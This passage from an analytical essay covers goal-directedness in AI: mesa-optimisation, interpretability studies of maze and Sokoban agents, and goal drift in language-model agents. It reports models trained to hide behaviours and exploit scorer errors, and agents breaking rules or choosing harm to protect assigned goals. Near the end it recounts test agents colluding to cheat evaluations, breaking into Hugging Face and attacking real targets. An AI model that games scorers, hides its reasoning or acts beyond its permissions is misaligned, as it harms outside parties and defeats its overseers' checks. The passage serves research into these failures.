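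Carlsmith thinks systems can fall anywhere between these extremes, and that people are somewhere in the middle. Varied tasks favour explicit reasoning about means and ends, but habits are often quicker and better in familiar settings.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a possibility called *mesa-optimisation*. Training searches for a network that earns a high reward, and that network might itself search through possible actions, comparing them by how well they meet an objective of its own. That objective could match the reward throughout training but differ from it later.

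One can expect AI to be dangerous without expecting it to have a goal slot. The first very capable systems might be a mess of conflicting parts, and their behavior would then depend on how they resolved those conflicts. On this view, building a system with a stable goal slot would be a major achievement. A vastly more capable system would probably resolve its internal conflicts and behave as if it had a single goal, but by then it would not let anyone change that goal.

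A capable agent may not need a fixed outermost goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* points out that many people are goal-directed even though they have no goal "baked into the brain" that they use to choose actions. One commenter on the essay imagines a safe AI made of many carefully improved parts that serve many purposes, and doubts that reorganising it around a goal would improve it.

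None of these views comes with an agreed test, but each suggests what an investigator would find.

| View | What should be inside the network | What an edit should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean goal-directedness | One representation of the goal, separate from the skills | Redirect all the skills without damaging them |
| Mesa-optimisation | A process that compares options, and a measure that it compares them by | Change which option wins, if the edit changes the measure |
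| Messy goal-directedness | Several partial goals and habits, active in different situations | Work in some situations and not others, and perhaps damage skills |
| No outermost goal | Many purposes, with none that the rest serve | Change one purpose and leave the others |

### The coin at the end of the level

Behaviour in a familiar setting cannot distinguish these possibilities, but changing the setting sometimes helps. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives the example of two programs that play noughts and crosses identically, one by searching for the best move and the other by looking its moves up in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, only the searching program still plays perfectly.

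Lauro Langosco and colleagues made a similar change to CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and collects a coin at the right end. After training an agent, they moved the coin. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its designers did not intend. An agent trained on levels with the coin in many places learned to collect it.

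The experiment shows that "get the coin" was the wrong goal to attribute to the first agent. It does not show that the network contains information about another goal, such as reaching the end, because a habit of running to the right would produce the same behaviour.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that lets an observer draw conclusions from such experiments without looking inside the agent. Let π be what the agent does and π̂ something else it could have done. In slightly simplified form, the agent intends to cause a set of outcomes *Y* if

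$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi}\big]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies this condition. On the left is the agent's expected utility from what it does. On the right is its expected utility from the alternative if someone guarantees that *Y* turns out just as it would have under π.

Suppose that delivering a sample is worth 10 to the hospital robot and draining its battery is worth −2. Delivering is then worth 8 overall, and staying on the charger is worth 0. If the sample were certain to arrive anyway, staying would be worth 10 and the robot would stay, so it intends the delivery. If the battery were certain to drain anyway, staying would be worth −2 and the robot would still deliver, so it does not intend to drain its battery. The definition therefore explains how intending a side effect differs from expecting it, which Rao and Georgeff's logic did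 not. It also covers means. A robot that buys beans to make coffee intends to get the beans, because it would not buy them if it already had them.

An observer usually does not know the agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition of intention. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that adapts optimally to every change in its environment and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

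When Langosco and colleagues put the coin right in front of the first CoinRun agent, so that the agent was sure to get it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. The agent trained with coins in many places no longer headed for the end, so by this test it had intended to get the coin. A complete test would also have to check combinations of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible in practice.

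The test can also go wrong with systems that do not meet the theorem's conditions. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 translates French instructions for making an explosive, but refuses if the user adds that they already know how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user. Guaranteeing an outcome in words can also change other things, and a more plausible explanation is that the extra sentence made GPT-4 more likely to treat the request as dangerous.

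### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in the top right part. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the network with the cheese elsewhere. The network sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top right corner, and occasionally to neither.

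Researchers examined 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner at a fork. Using the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the fork to the cheese, both in a straight line and along the path, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time. Even after they allowed for the length of the path, the network was more likely to reach the cheese when it was closer to the fork in a straight line.

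Mini and colleagues next looked at the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes from the picture of the maze. About halfway through the network, these form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. In 11 of the channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the values in those channels with values from other mazes. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. They could also redirect the network by raising one of the 32,768 activations at this point. The network then often headed for the corresponding part of the maze instead of the cheese.

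The network therefore represents where the cheese is and uses that information. Mini and colleagues call this a goal representation, but one could equally say their edit gave the network a false belief about where the cheese was. Similarly, if someone moved the laboratory on the hospital robot's map, the robot would go to the wrong place, but its goal would be the same. To show that the goal was separate from the belief about location, an edit would have to make the network seek something other than cheese, wherever that thing was.

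The edits also gave only partial control, and they worked less well the further the chosen square was from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels instead of one raised the average probability of each step towards the chosen square only from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. These results fit the messy view best, since the network has at least two purposes whose influence depends on the situation, and one of them is spread over many parts.

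A follow-up, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, extended the work to mazes with several targets. The network chose between them mainly through areas of strongly negative activation, which marked places of interest and became much more positive as the agent collected things.

### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that learned to play the game very well from rewards alone. It had no explicit model of the game and no built-in planning algorithm, but it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

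Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network trained to move boxes to targets. They used *probes*, small models trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square, a probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait for five steps.

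They then edited the activations in puzzles that had a short solution and a long one. They added the pattern for "no box will leave this square" along the short route, and the pattern for a push along the long route at its start. When they edited the last layer, the network pushed the box along the long route and solved the puzzle in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random patterns of similar size. Similar edits to the agent's own route worked in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random patterns.

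In these experiments the network clearly uses the information the probes found. But Bush and colleagues changed a plan, which is closer to one of Bratman's intentions than to the goal that the plan serves. After the change, the network took a different route and still put the boxes on the targets.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read a similar network's plan without probes. A high value at a square in one of the network's *path channels* means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. When they erased the information that the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the same information from the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

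The researchers could also see the network build a plan by extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along a route and cancel it. If two routes for the same box compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers exist, because this network plans internally and evaluates routes by a learned measure that differs from its training reward. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, yet a route's activation does not reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that one connects to the target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. Its preference for short routes is therefore a regular feature of its behaviour that it does not represent as a goal, like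 the early queen moves that Cummins discussed.

The evidence that the network learned to plan is strong, but it is less clear that the network represents its objective separately. Some channels mark the target squares, and the network extends routes from those squares. However, the goal of putting boxes on targets seems to be built into the process that extends the routes. Neither study identifies a part of the network that an engineer could edit to make it plan to put boxes against walls instead. The plans persist from one move to the next, but this does not mean that the goal is stored separately.

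This type of network is also unusually easy to interpret, because its layers have the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of another type and in a second game, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### A language model on a grid

Language models have no layer whose units are arranged like the squares of a board. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moves through text grids. Symbols show the walls, the open squares, the goal square and the model's position. The prompt tells the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and the model reasons in writing before each move.

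The researchers first tested the model's behaviour. On the smallest grids, 7 by 7, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on the largest, 15 by 15. The figure was 100% on grids without internal walls and 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit of heading for one corner, which partly explained the cheese network's behaviour.

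In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). The researchers suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with success in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

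They then used probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The best type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, where a simpler, linear probe identified only 39.1%. Depending on grid size, the better probe correctly labelled the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases and the model's own square in 72% to 100%, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same labels. Its single best guesses for the goal's and the model's positions were less than two squares off on average. The probe was less accurate at identifying walls.

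The decoded maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. That figure is hard to interpret, because in open space two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal, so even a random mistake would often be right on a slightly different map. The reverse comparison is more informative. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the real grid for the smallest grids and 61.1% for the largest. The decoded map therefore seems to be an imprecise copy of the information the model uses.

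After the model had written out its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. Probes for the model's future moves predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5% before reasoning, where guessing would score 25%. But they became worse at predicting five or more moves in a row. Before reasoning, the best probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

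The researchers think reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards its next action. However, the probes covered only the last three tokens (pieces of text) before or after the reasoning, so the model could still have had access to the map through the part of the prompt that contains the grid.

A probe shows only that information is present. To test whether the model used it, the researchers took activations from a run in which the goal or the model was somewhere else, making a different move correct, and copied them into the original run. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, but this test is much less specific, because replacing everything the model has computed about the text of the grid is more or less the same as showing it a different grid.

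The study therefore provides good evidence that the model represents roughly where the goal square is. It does not identify a single layer where the model uses that information, and it does not test for a separable or lasting goal. The model would also need to represent the square's location if the prompt told it to avoid the square. One way to look for a goal would be to give the model instructions to reach the square and to avoid it on the same grids, and see which activations differ.

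### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

Rajcic and Søgaard reach their conclusion, that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a model fits the system, by criticising both behavioural tests and attempts to look inside. Their main target is a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues that goal. They discuss a mouse that may or may not be after some cheese, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

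1. The result depends on how the observer models the situation. If every move takes the mouse into a black hole, one cannot distinguish heading for the hole from wandering at random. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the hole depends on how one defines its influence over the outcome.
2. Behaviour does not settle exactly what the goal is. The mouse may want any cheese, this piece of cheese or relief from hunger, and one can always add more detail to the description.
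3. The models behind these measures treat other agents as part of the background. If two mice race for the cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes impractical.
4. Looking inside does not solve the problem. Two systems can pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms. A goal can also depend partly on the surroundings, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow.

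To support the fourth step, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained separate classifiers to tell, from a network's weights alone, which task it had learned, but these did no better than chance. They would prefer researchers to put agents in realistic simulations with other agents and observe what they do.

They largely accept the reply that measures of goal-directedness are useful heuristics even if they are not objective, as long as researchers are open about their assumptions. The experiments also have another defence, which is that behaviour can rule goals out even though it cannot single out one goal from every possible description. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" predicted the same behaviour until Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, and then "get the coin" no longer predicted what the agent did. Other researchers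 could repeat that test without sharing a theory of goals. Similarly, a researcher who needs to know whether the mouse wants this particular piece of cheese can swap it for another.

The experiment with 1,000 networks is also weak evidence that nobody can find goals by looking inside a network. Sorting points into two groups is a poor example of pursuing a goal, and the classifiers had only the raw weights to work with. In the maze and Sokoban studies, researchers examined what a network computed in a known situation, then changed those computations to see the effect. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the same main mechanisms in four more networks they had trained separately. Networks of the same design can therefore learn similar solutions, although a network of another design might not.

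Dependence on the observer's model and difficulty with several agents remain serious problems for any single score of goal-directedness, but engineers often don't need such a score. For example, an engineer who knows that the CoinRun agent runs past the coin knows enough to decide whether it is safe to use on levels where the coin moves.

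## Goals of language-model agents: instructions, training and reasoning

An operator can often read a language-model agent's goal in its instructions. If a nurse types "take sample s17 to the laboratory by 17:00", those words are part of the text the model works from. But the agent's behaviour also depends on dispositions the model acquired in training and on conclusions it reaches while working, and either can lead the agent to pursue something the nurse never mentioned.

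A language model reads a piece of text, its *context*, and writes more text. A programmer turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes a command, and an ordinary program called a *harness* carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model reads the context again and writes the next command. The context usually starts with a *system prompt*, in which the operator describes the agent's job and rules. Many agents also keep notes in files, which the harness can load into later contexts. Training sets the model's weights in advance, so most of what changes between steps is text.

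### One delivery, three sources

Suppose a model of this kind controls the hospital robot.

1. At 16:00 the nurse types her instruction. It is a stored goal, because the model reads it before every step and she can change it.
2. On the way, a visitor asks whose blood it is, and the robot politely declines to answer. Nobody told it to do this. Training has given the model a disposition to protect private information. Training is also the reason the model acts on the nurse's words at all. A model that had only learned to continue text might have responded to her instruction by writing another one like it.
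3. At 16:20 the lift's controller reports a fault. The model reasons that the battery won't last the long route and concludes that it needs a porter. It has derived this subgoal from the delivery goal and its beliefs about the lift and the battery.
4. It adds "find a porter" to its task list. The harness shows the model this list at every step, so the subgoal is now stored as well.
5. At 16:40 the context is almost full. The harness replaces the older part with a summary, which leaves out the fault report.
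6. At 16:45 the controller reports that the lift works. Nothing in the context connects the lift with the porter, so the robot goes on looking for one.

After the summary, little distinguishes "find a porter" from something the nurse wrote. This is the goal alienation that Wang described in NARS, and here a careless summary is enough to cause it. The robot could have avoided it by recording the reason too, as in "find a porter for s17, because the lift is out of order".

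### When the text goes missing

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how such summaries affect standing rules. In each test, an agent received a rule early in a long session, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later a request that it could carry out only by breaking that rule. None of the seven models broke a rule with the whole session in context, but after a single round of summarising they did in 30% of cases.

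To check that the missing rule was responsible, Chen gave one of the models, GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, GLM-5.1 never broke it. The model also followed the rule in a long, unsummarised context, so length alone did not cause the violations. How often GLM-5.1 broke rules also depended on which model wrote the summaries. It did so in 7% of cases when it worked from its own and in 53% when it worked from those of another model, DeepSeek-V4.

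The effect of summarising also depends on where the operator puts the rule. Summarising had no effect when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness left unchanged, but violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rule was a standing instruction from the user. An operator can therefore protect a goal by keeping it in the system prompt or by adding it again after every summary. In Chen's tests, adding it again brought violations back to zero.

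Violations of rules specific to one company rose most, by 50 points. Violations of general safety rules, such as not deleting a production database, rose by only 6, because models tend to follow these rules even when nobody states them. Training might make up for a rule about patients' privacy that the robot's summary dropped, but not for a dropped rule that blood samples go to the third floor.

### When the text stays but the agent drifts

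An agent can also move away from a goal that is still in its context, which researchers call *goal drift*. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes *commitment drift*, in which the goal is missing from later contexts, from *binding drift*, in which the goal is present but no longer linked to its object. The robot would show binding drift if its list still included "deliver the sample" but the robot had lost track of which sample to deliver.

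Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied agents that kept a clear statement of the goal and faced pressure to do something else. The agents managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to cut emissions. The researchers measured drift at each step as

$$GD_t = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

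where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that suit the stated goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that suit the competing one. Drift is 0 if all the money is in the right stocks and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones.

The older model GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps, while a range of models from 2025 hardly did. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even more money into the wrong stocks, although the goal in their system prompt was still to maximise profit. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal.

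Another test resembles the robot's search for a porter. The system prompt gave the agent a temporary subgoal of minimising emissions, purely as a means, and told it to return to maximising profit once it passed a certain threshold. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after a 32-step first phase, most recognised that profit was now the goal. They put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental ones they already held, so the subgoal still affected their portfolios after the reason for it had gone. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated all its drift within ten steps.

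The researchers also edited the system prompt partway through, changing the goal from maximising profit to minimising emissions without telling the agent. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Editing a stored goal is supposed to change what the agent pursues, but here it sometimes failed, probably because the context also contained the agent's earlier trades, from which it could infer the old goal. An operator who edits an agent's goal should therefore tell the agent or clear its history.

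Some apparent drift is only misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini drifted under a vaguer system prompt but stopped when the prompt made clear that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal. The setting also matters, since most models recovered from inherited drift much better in a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to put insured patients first. Drift does not have to grow with every step. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that it levelled off in long conversations, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level.

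### What training adds to an instruction

If an agent drifts from its instructions more easily in one direction than the other, the difference may come from training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. Comments in the code argued for breaking the rule. The researchers tested each conflict in both directions. For example, in one test the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, and in another these were swapped.

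GPT-5 mini followed the speed rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned a rule against anonymising user records, but hardly ever broke the opposite rule. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, was most likely to abandon the rule that protected privacy.

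Some of this may be reasoning from evidence. One comment was a notice that auditors had found a serious breach of privacy law. If an agent believed the notice, it could reasonably infer that the operator no longer wanted the old rule. It would then be reinterpreting its instructions as inverse reward design recommends. But like the ward clerk's false report, such a comment gives whoever writes it some control over the agent's goals. If the model is reasoning from evidence, training may have its effect by making some arguments more persuasive to it than others.

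Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tried to measure how much weight a model gives to a goal. They studied one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in dilemmas where it had to do something harmful or lose a goal it had been given. First they asked it to compare pairs of goals and say which would be worse to lose. They then gave each goal a score $u$ so that

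$$P(\text{losing } i \text{ is worse than losing } j) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

A single scale of this kind agreed with the model's answers for 99% of the pairs. A similar scale for the severity of harms agreed with 98%. The researchers then used both scores to predict the model's choices in the dilemmas:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{refuse})} \approx \alpha + \beta_G\,(\text{importance of goal}) + \beta_H\,(\text{severity of harm})$$

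The formula accounted for more than half of the variation in dilemmas not used to fit it. It predicts that a more important goal raises the log-odds of the model choosing harm by the same amount, whatever the harm is. An increase of 1 would raise the probability of harm from 12% to 27% in one dilemma and from 50% to 73% in another. How strongly a goal named in the prompt affects the choice depends in large part on the model.

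The model took harmful actions less often when it had to discover the dilemma by reading through a simulated mailbox. That might suggest caution, but Jaipersaud and Creager separate two factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{the model reaches a decision}) \times P(\text{harm, if it does})$$

A harm rate of 10% could come from a model that always reaches a decision and refuses nine times in ten, or from one that reaches a decision only a fifth of the time and then chooses harm in half of those cases. In the mailbox tests, the rate was low mainly because many runs never reached a decision. A more capable agent might reach a decision more often.

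### Asking a model what it has learned

An operator can read the text in a model's context but not the dispositions in its weights. Besides probing the network, the operator can ask the model about them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed randomly generated preferences, without stating those preferences. The trained models then described how much each feature of the options mattered to them, and their descriptions correlated with how much each feature had influenced their choices. The original models' descriptions showed almost no correlation with these influences, so the trained models weren't just making sensible guesses.

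Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied when this ability appears. They trained open models to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, was buying a washing machine, and his hidden preferences weighted five features, including noise and price. The training data contained only his choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

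| Stage of training | Correlation between choices and hidden preferences | Correlation between choices and stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, the model could act on Samsa's preferences but could not describe them. By the later stage it could do both, although nobody had trained it to describe anything. Information about the preferences had also moved five or six layers earlier in the network, where Atkinson and colleagues suggest the model's existing mechanisms for producing descriptions could use it. To test this, they trained a smaller model that had failed to describe its preferences, this time changing only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, and its descriptions became much more accurate. However, the experiment concerns the preferences of characters, and a model might be worse at describing its own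 goals.

A model can report a decision accurately without having observed itself making it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that the model may simply be repeating knowledge about itself that it stored during training. They also retested an experiment in which models seemed to notice when researchers had altered their activations, adding trials that used only the prompt to steer the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual. An auditor can still use a report that draws on stored knowledge, provided the same knowledge drives the behaviour. If later training changed the behaviour but not the knowledge, the report would be out of date.

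Other researchers train models to report their own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each of many copies of a model one known behaviour. They then trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that made each copy describe its own behaviour. They attached the adapter to 56 models that others had trained to hide a behaviour and deny it. An auditing program that used the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

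The adapter did less well on a model with a unified hidden purpose. Researchers had trained this model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and had given it dozens of habits to serve this purpose. The model reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter, up from 2 without the adapter, but never reported trying to get high scores. The adapter may have missed the purpose because it had learned to report only one behaviour per model. Or the network may contain the habits but no representation of the purpose behind them, like the chess program that brought its queen out early.

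Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter's success ranged from nearly perfect to zero across seven hidden behaviours. Where it failed completely, it made the model describe wrong behaviours more than 95% of the time. Their method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented ones, but it trains a new adapter for each model using that model's training data, so an auditor without that data cannot use it.

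### Giving the agent a map of subgoals

Language models also make mistakes when they derive subgoals. In the game Minecraft, for example, a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds, and a model may try to smelt them instead. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, propose storing such prerequisites in a *goal-oriented graph*. Each node is a goal, and the links show which other goals must be met first. A diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks, the diamonds require an iron pickaxe, the pickaxe requires iron ingots, and so on. The harness finds the part of the graph relevant to the current goal and adds it to the context. In a stricter version, it also rejects any action that the model proposes out of order.

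The evidence comes from an earlier Minecraft experiment, in which a language model built the graph from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. Agents attempted each of 66 tasks 30 times. With the graph, agents using either Llama 3.2-Vision or Gemma 3 completed about 72% of the tasks involving gold. On the hardest tasks, which involved diamonds, the success rate was 66% with Llama and 32% with Gemma. No other method got above 12% on either group. These are old models, and newer ones may need less help. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the graphs outside Minecraft, which has unusually complete instructions.

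A graph like this would have helped the robot. The harness keeps the graph outside the context, so the link between the porter and the delivery would not have been lost when the context was summarised. But the model still has to judge which goals it has achieved. If it wrongly marks "sample handed over" as done, the record will show a series of completed steps with no sign of the error. Leung and colleagues regard this as the most dangerous way for such a system to fail, and suggest requiring evidence from the environment for important steps, such as a scan at the laboratory door.

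The graph also does nothing to choose the goal at the top.

### Reasoning about the top goal

A capable model might apply the same reasoning to its top goal. Some people who work on AI safety expect this to happen by default, for roughly these reasons:

1. An agent with long, open-ended tasks has to think about which subgoals serve its goals, and it will sometimes think about the goals themselves.
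2. What a model takes to be its main goal is a belief about itself, and it may be wrong. If a harness keeps reminding it of a coding problem, it may act as though solving that problem were its whole purpose.
3. Such beliefs affect behaviour. A hunger striker has a strong drive to eat, but decides that something else matters more, and some hunger strikers die as a result.
4. A model that changes its mind about its main goal could therefore start to behave very differently, although nobody has changed its instructions or its weights.

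The robot's model might have assumed that its purpose was to do what staff ask. It might then notice that it also cares about patients, conclude that obeying staff was only a way of helping patients, and start overruling the nurse.

The main reply is that thinking about a goal is different from changing it. People can question whether thirst is good, but they cannot decide to stop being thirsty. A language model may conclude that it would rather stop producing text, but it can only express this by producing more. Developers have used enormous amounts of computation to train models to follow instructions, so reasoning may not be able to change that disposition either.

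A hunger striker still feels hunger but doesn't eat, so a drive can persist without controlling what someone does. The reply is therefore more convincing as an argument that a model's disposition to follow instructions would remain than that it would control what the model does. It is also more convincing as an argument that a model wouldn't abandon its instructions than that it wouldn't reinterpret them, because a disposition to follow instructions doesn't determine whose instructions count or what they mean. People who make this reply accept that a model might find a creative misreading.

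In Menon and colleagues' drift experiments, models that reasoned before acting were better at resisting drift inherited from a weaker agent, and reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 notice that its goal had changed. Reasoning mostly brought these agents back to their instructions, but they had a clear goal and a choice between two options, so they had little to reinterpret.

### Learning how the scorer works

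In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking challenges broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the program that scored their answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

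The task did not include learning how the scorer worked, but an agent could have derived that goal from it. An agent that wants to pass a challenge, believes the challenge is impossible, and knows that a program decides who has passed would naturally study that program. Alternatively, training on automatically scored tasks may have left the models with a general tendency to seek high scores. Researchers could test these explanations by telling agents that they can get full credit for reporting a challenge as impossible. If the agents had only derived the goal from the task, most should then lose interest in the scorer.

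The message board also worked as a shared memory. When one agent posted a subgoal, the subgoal entered the context of every agent that read the post. Those agents could adopt it without working it out again, much as the robot took "find a porter" from its own list.

Investigators can judge motives like these partly because agents write out their reasoning, but agents can leave things out. If a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned a shortcut, the model might learn to stop taking shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them. Someone who read only the reasoning could not tell which had happened.

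### If the model knew that the target was real

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also had an incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents acted against real people and organisations without permission during tests on hacking tasks. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were switched off. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which counts 19 such cases in 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its task by getting malicious code into a real software project. The paper did not establish how far the model had recognised that it was dealing with real people.

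AISI later examined why the model had done this, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Running the scenario again and telling the model that its target is a real, unrelated person could test whether the model's beliefs about the target matter. If it then attacked less often, those beliefs would be limiting its goals. If it attacked just as often, the result would have two possible explanations.

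The model might not believe what it was told. A message in the middle of a test is weak evidence that the target is real, and an agent that thinks it is in a simulation can discount the message. In that case, the result would show how hard it is to change an agent's beliefs with a sentence, and those beliefs could still have influenced its goals.

Alternatively, the model might believe the message and attack anyway, expecting the harm as Fasli's bomber does. Realism constraints would not prevent this, because an attack on a real person is possible.

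Researchers could help to separate these explanations with a second message telling the model, in the same place and tone as the first, that the project no longer accepts outside code. If the attacks then stopped, the model must have believed messages of this kind. Its beliefs about what was possible would then be limiting its goals, even though its beliefs about whom it would harm were not.
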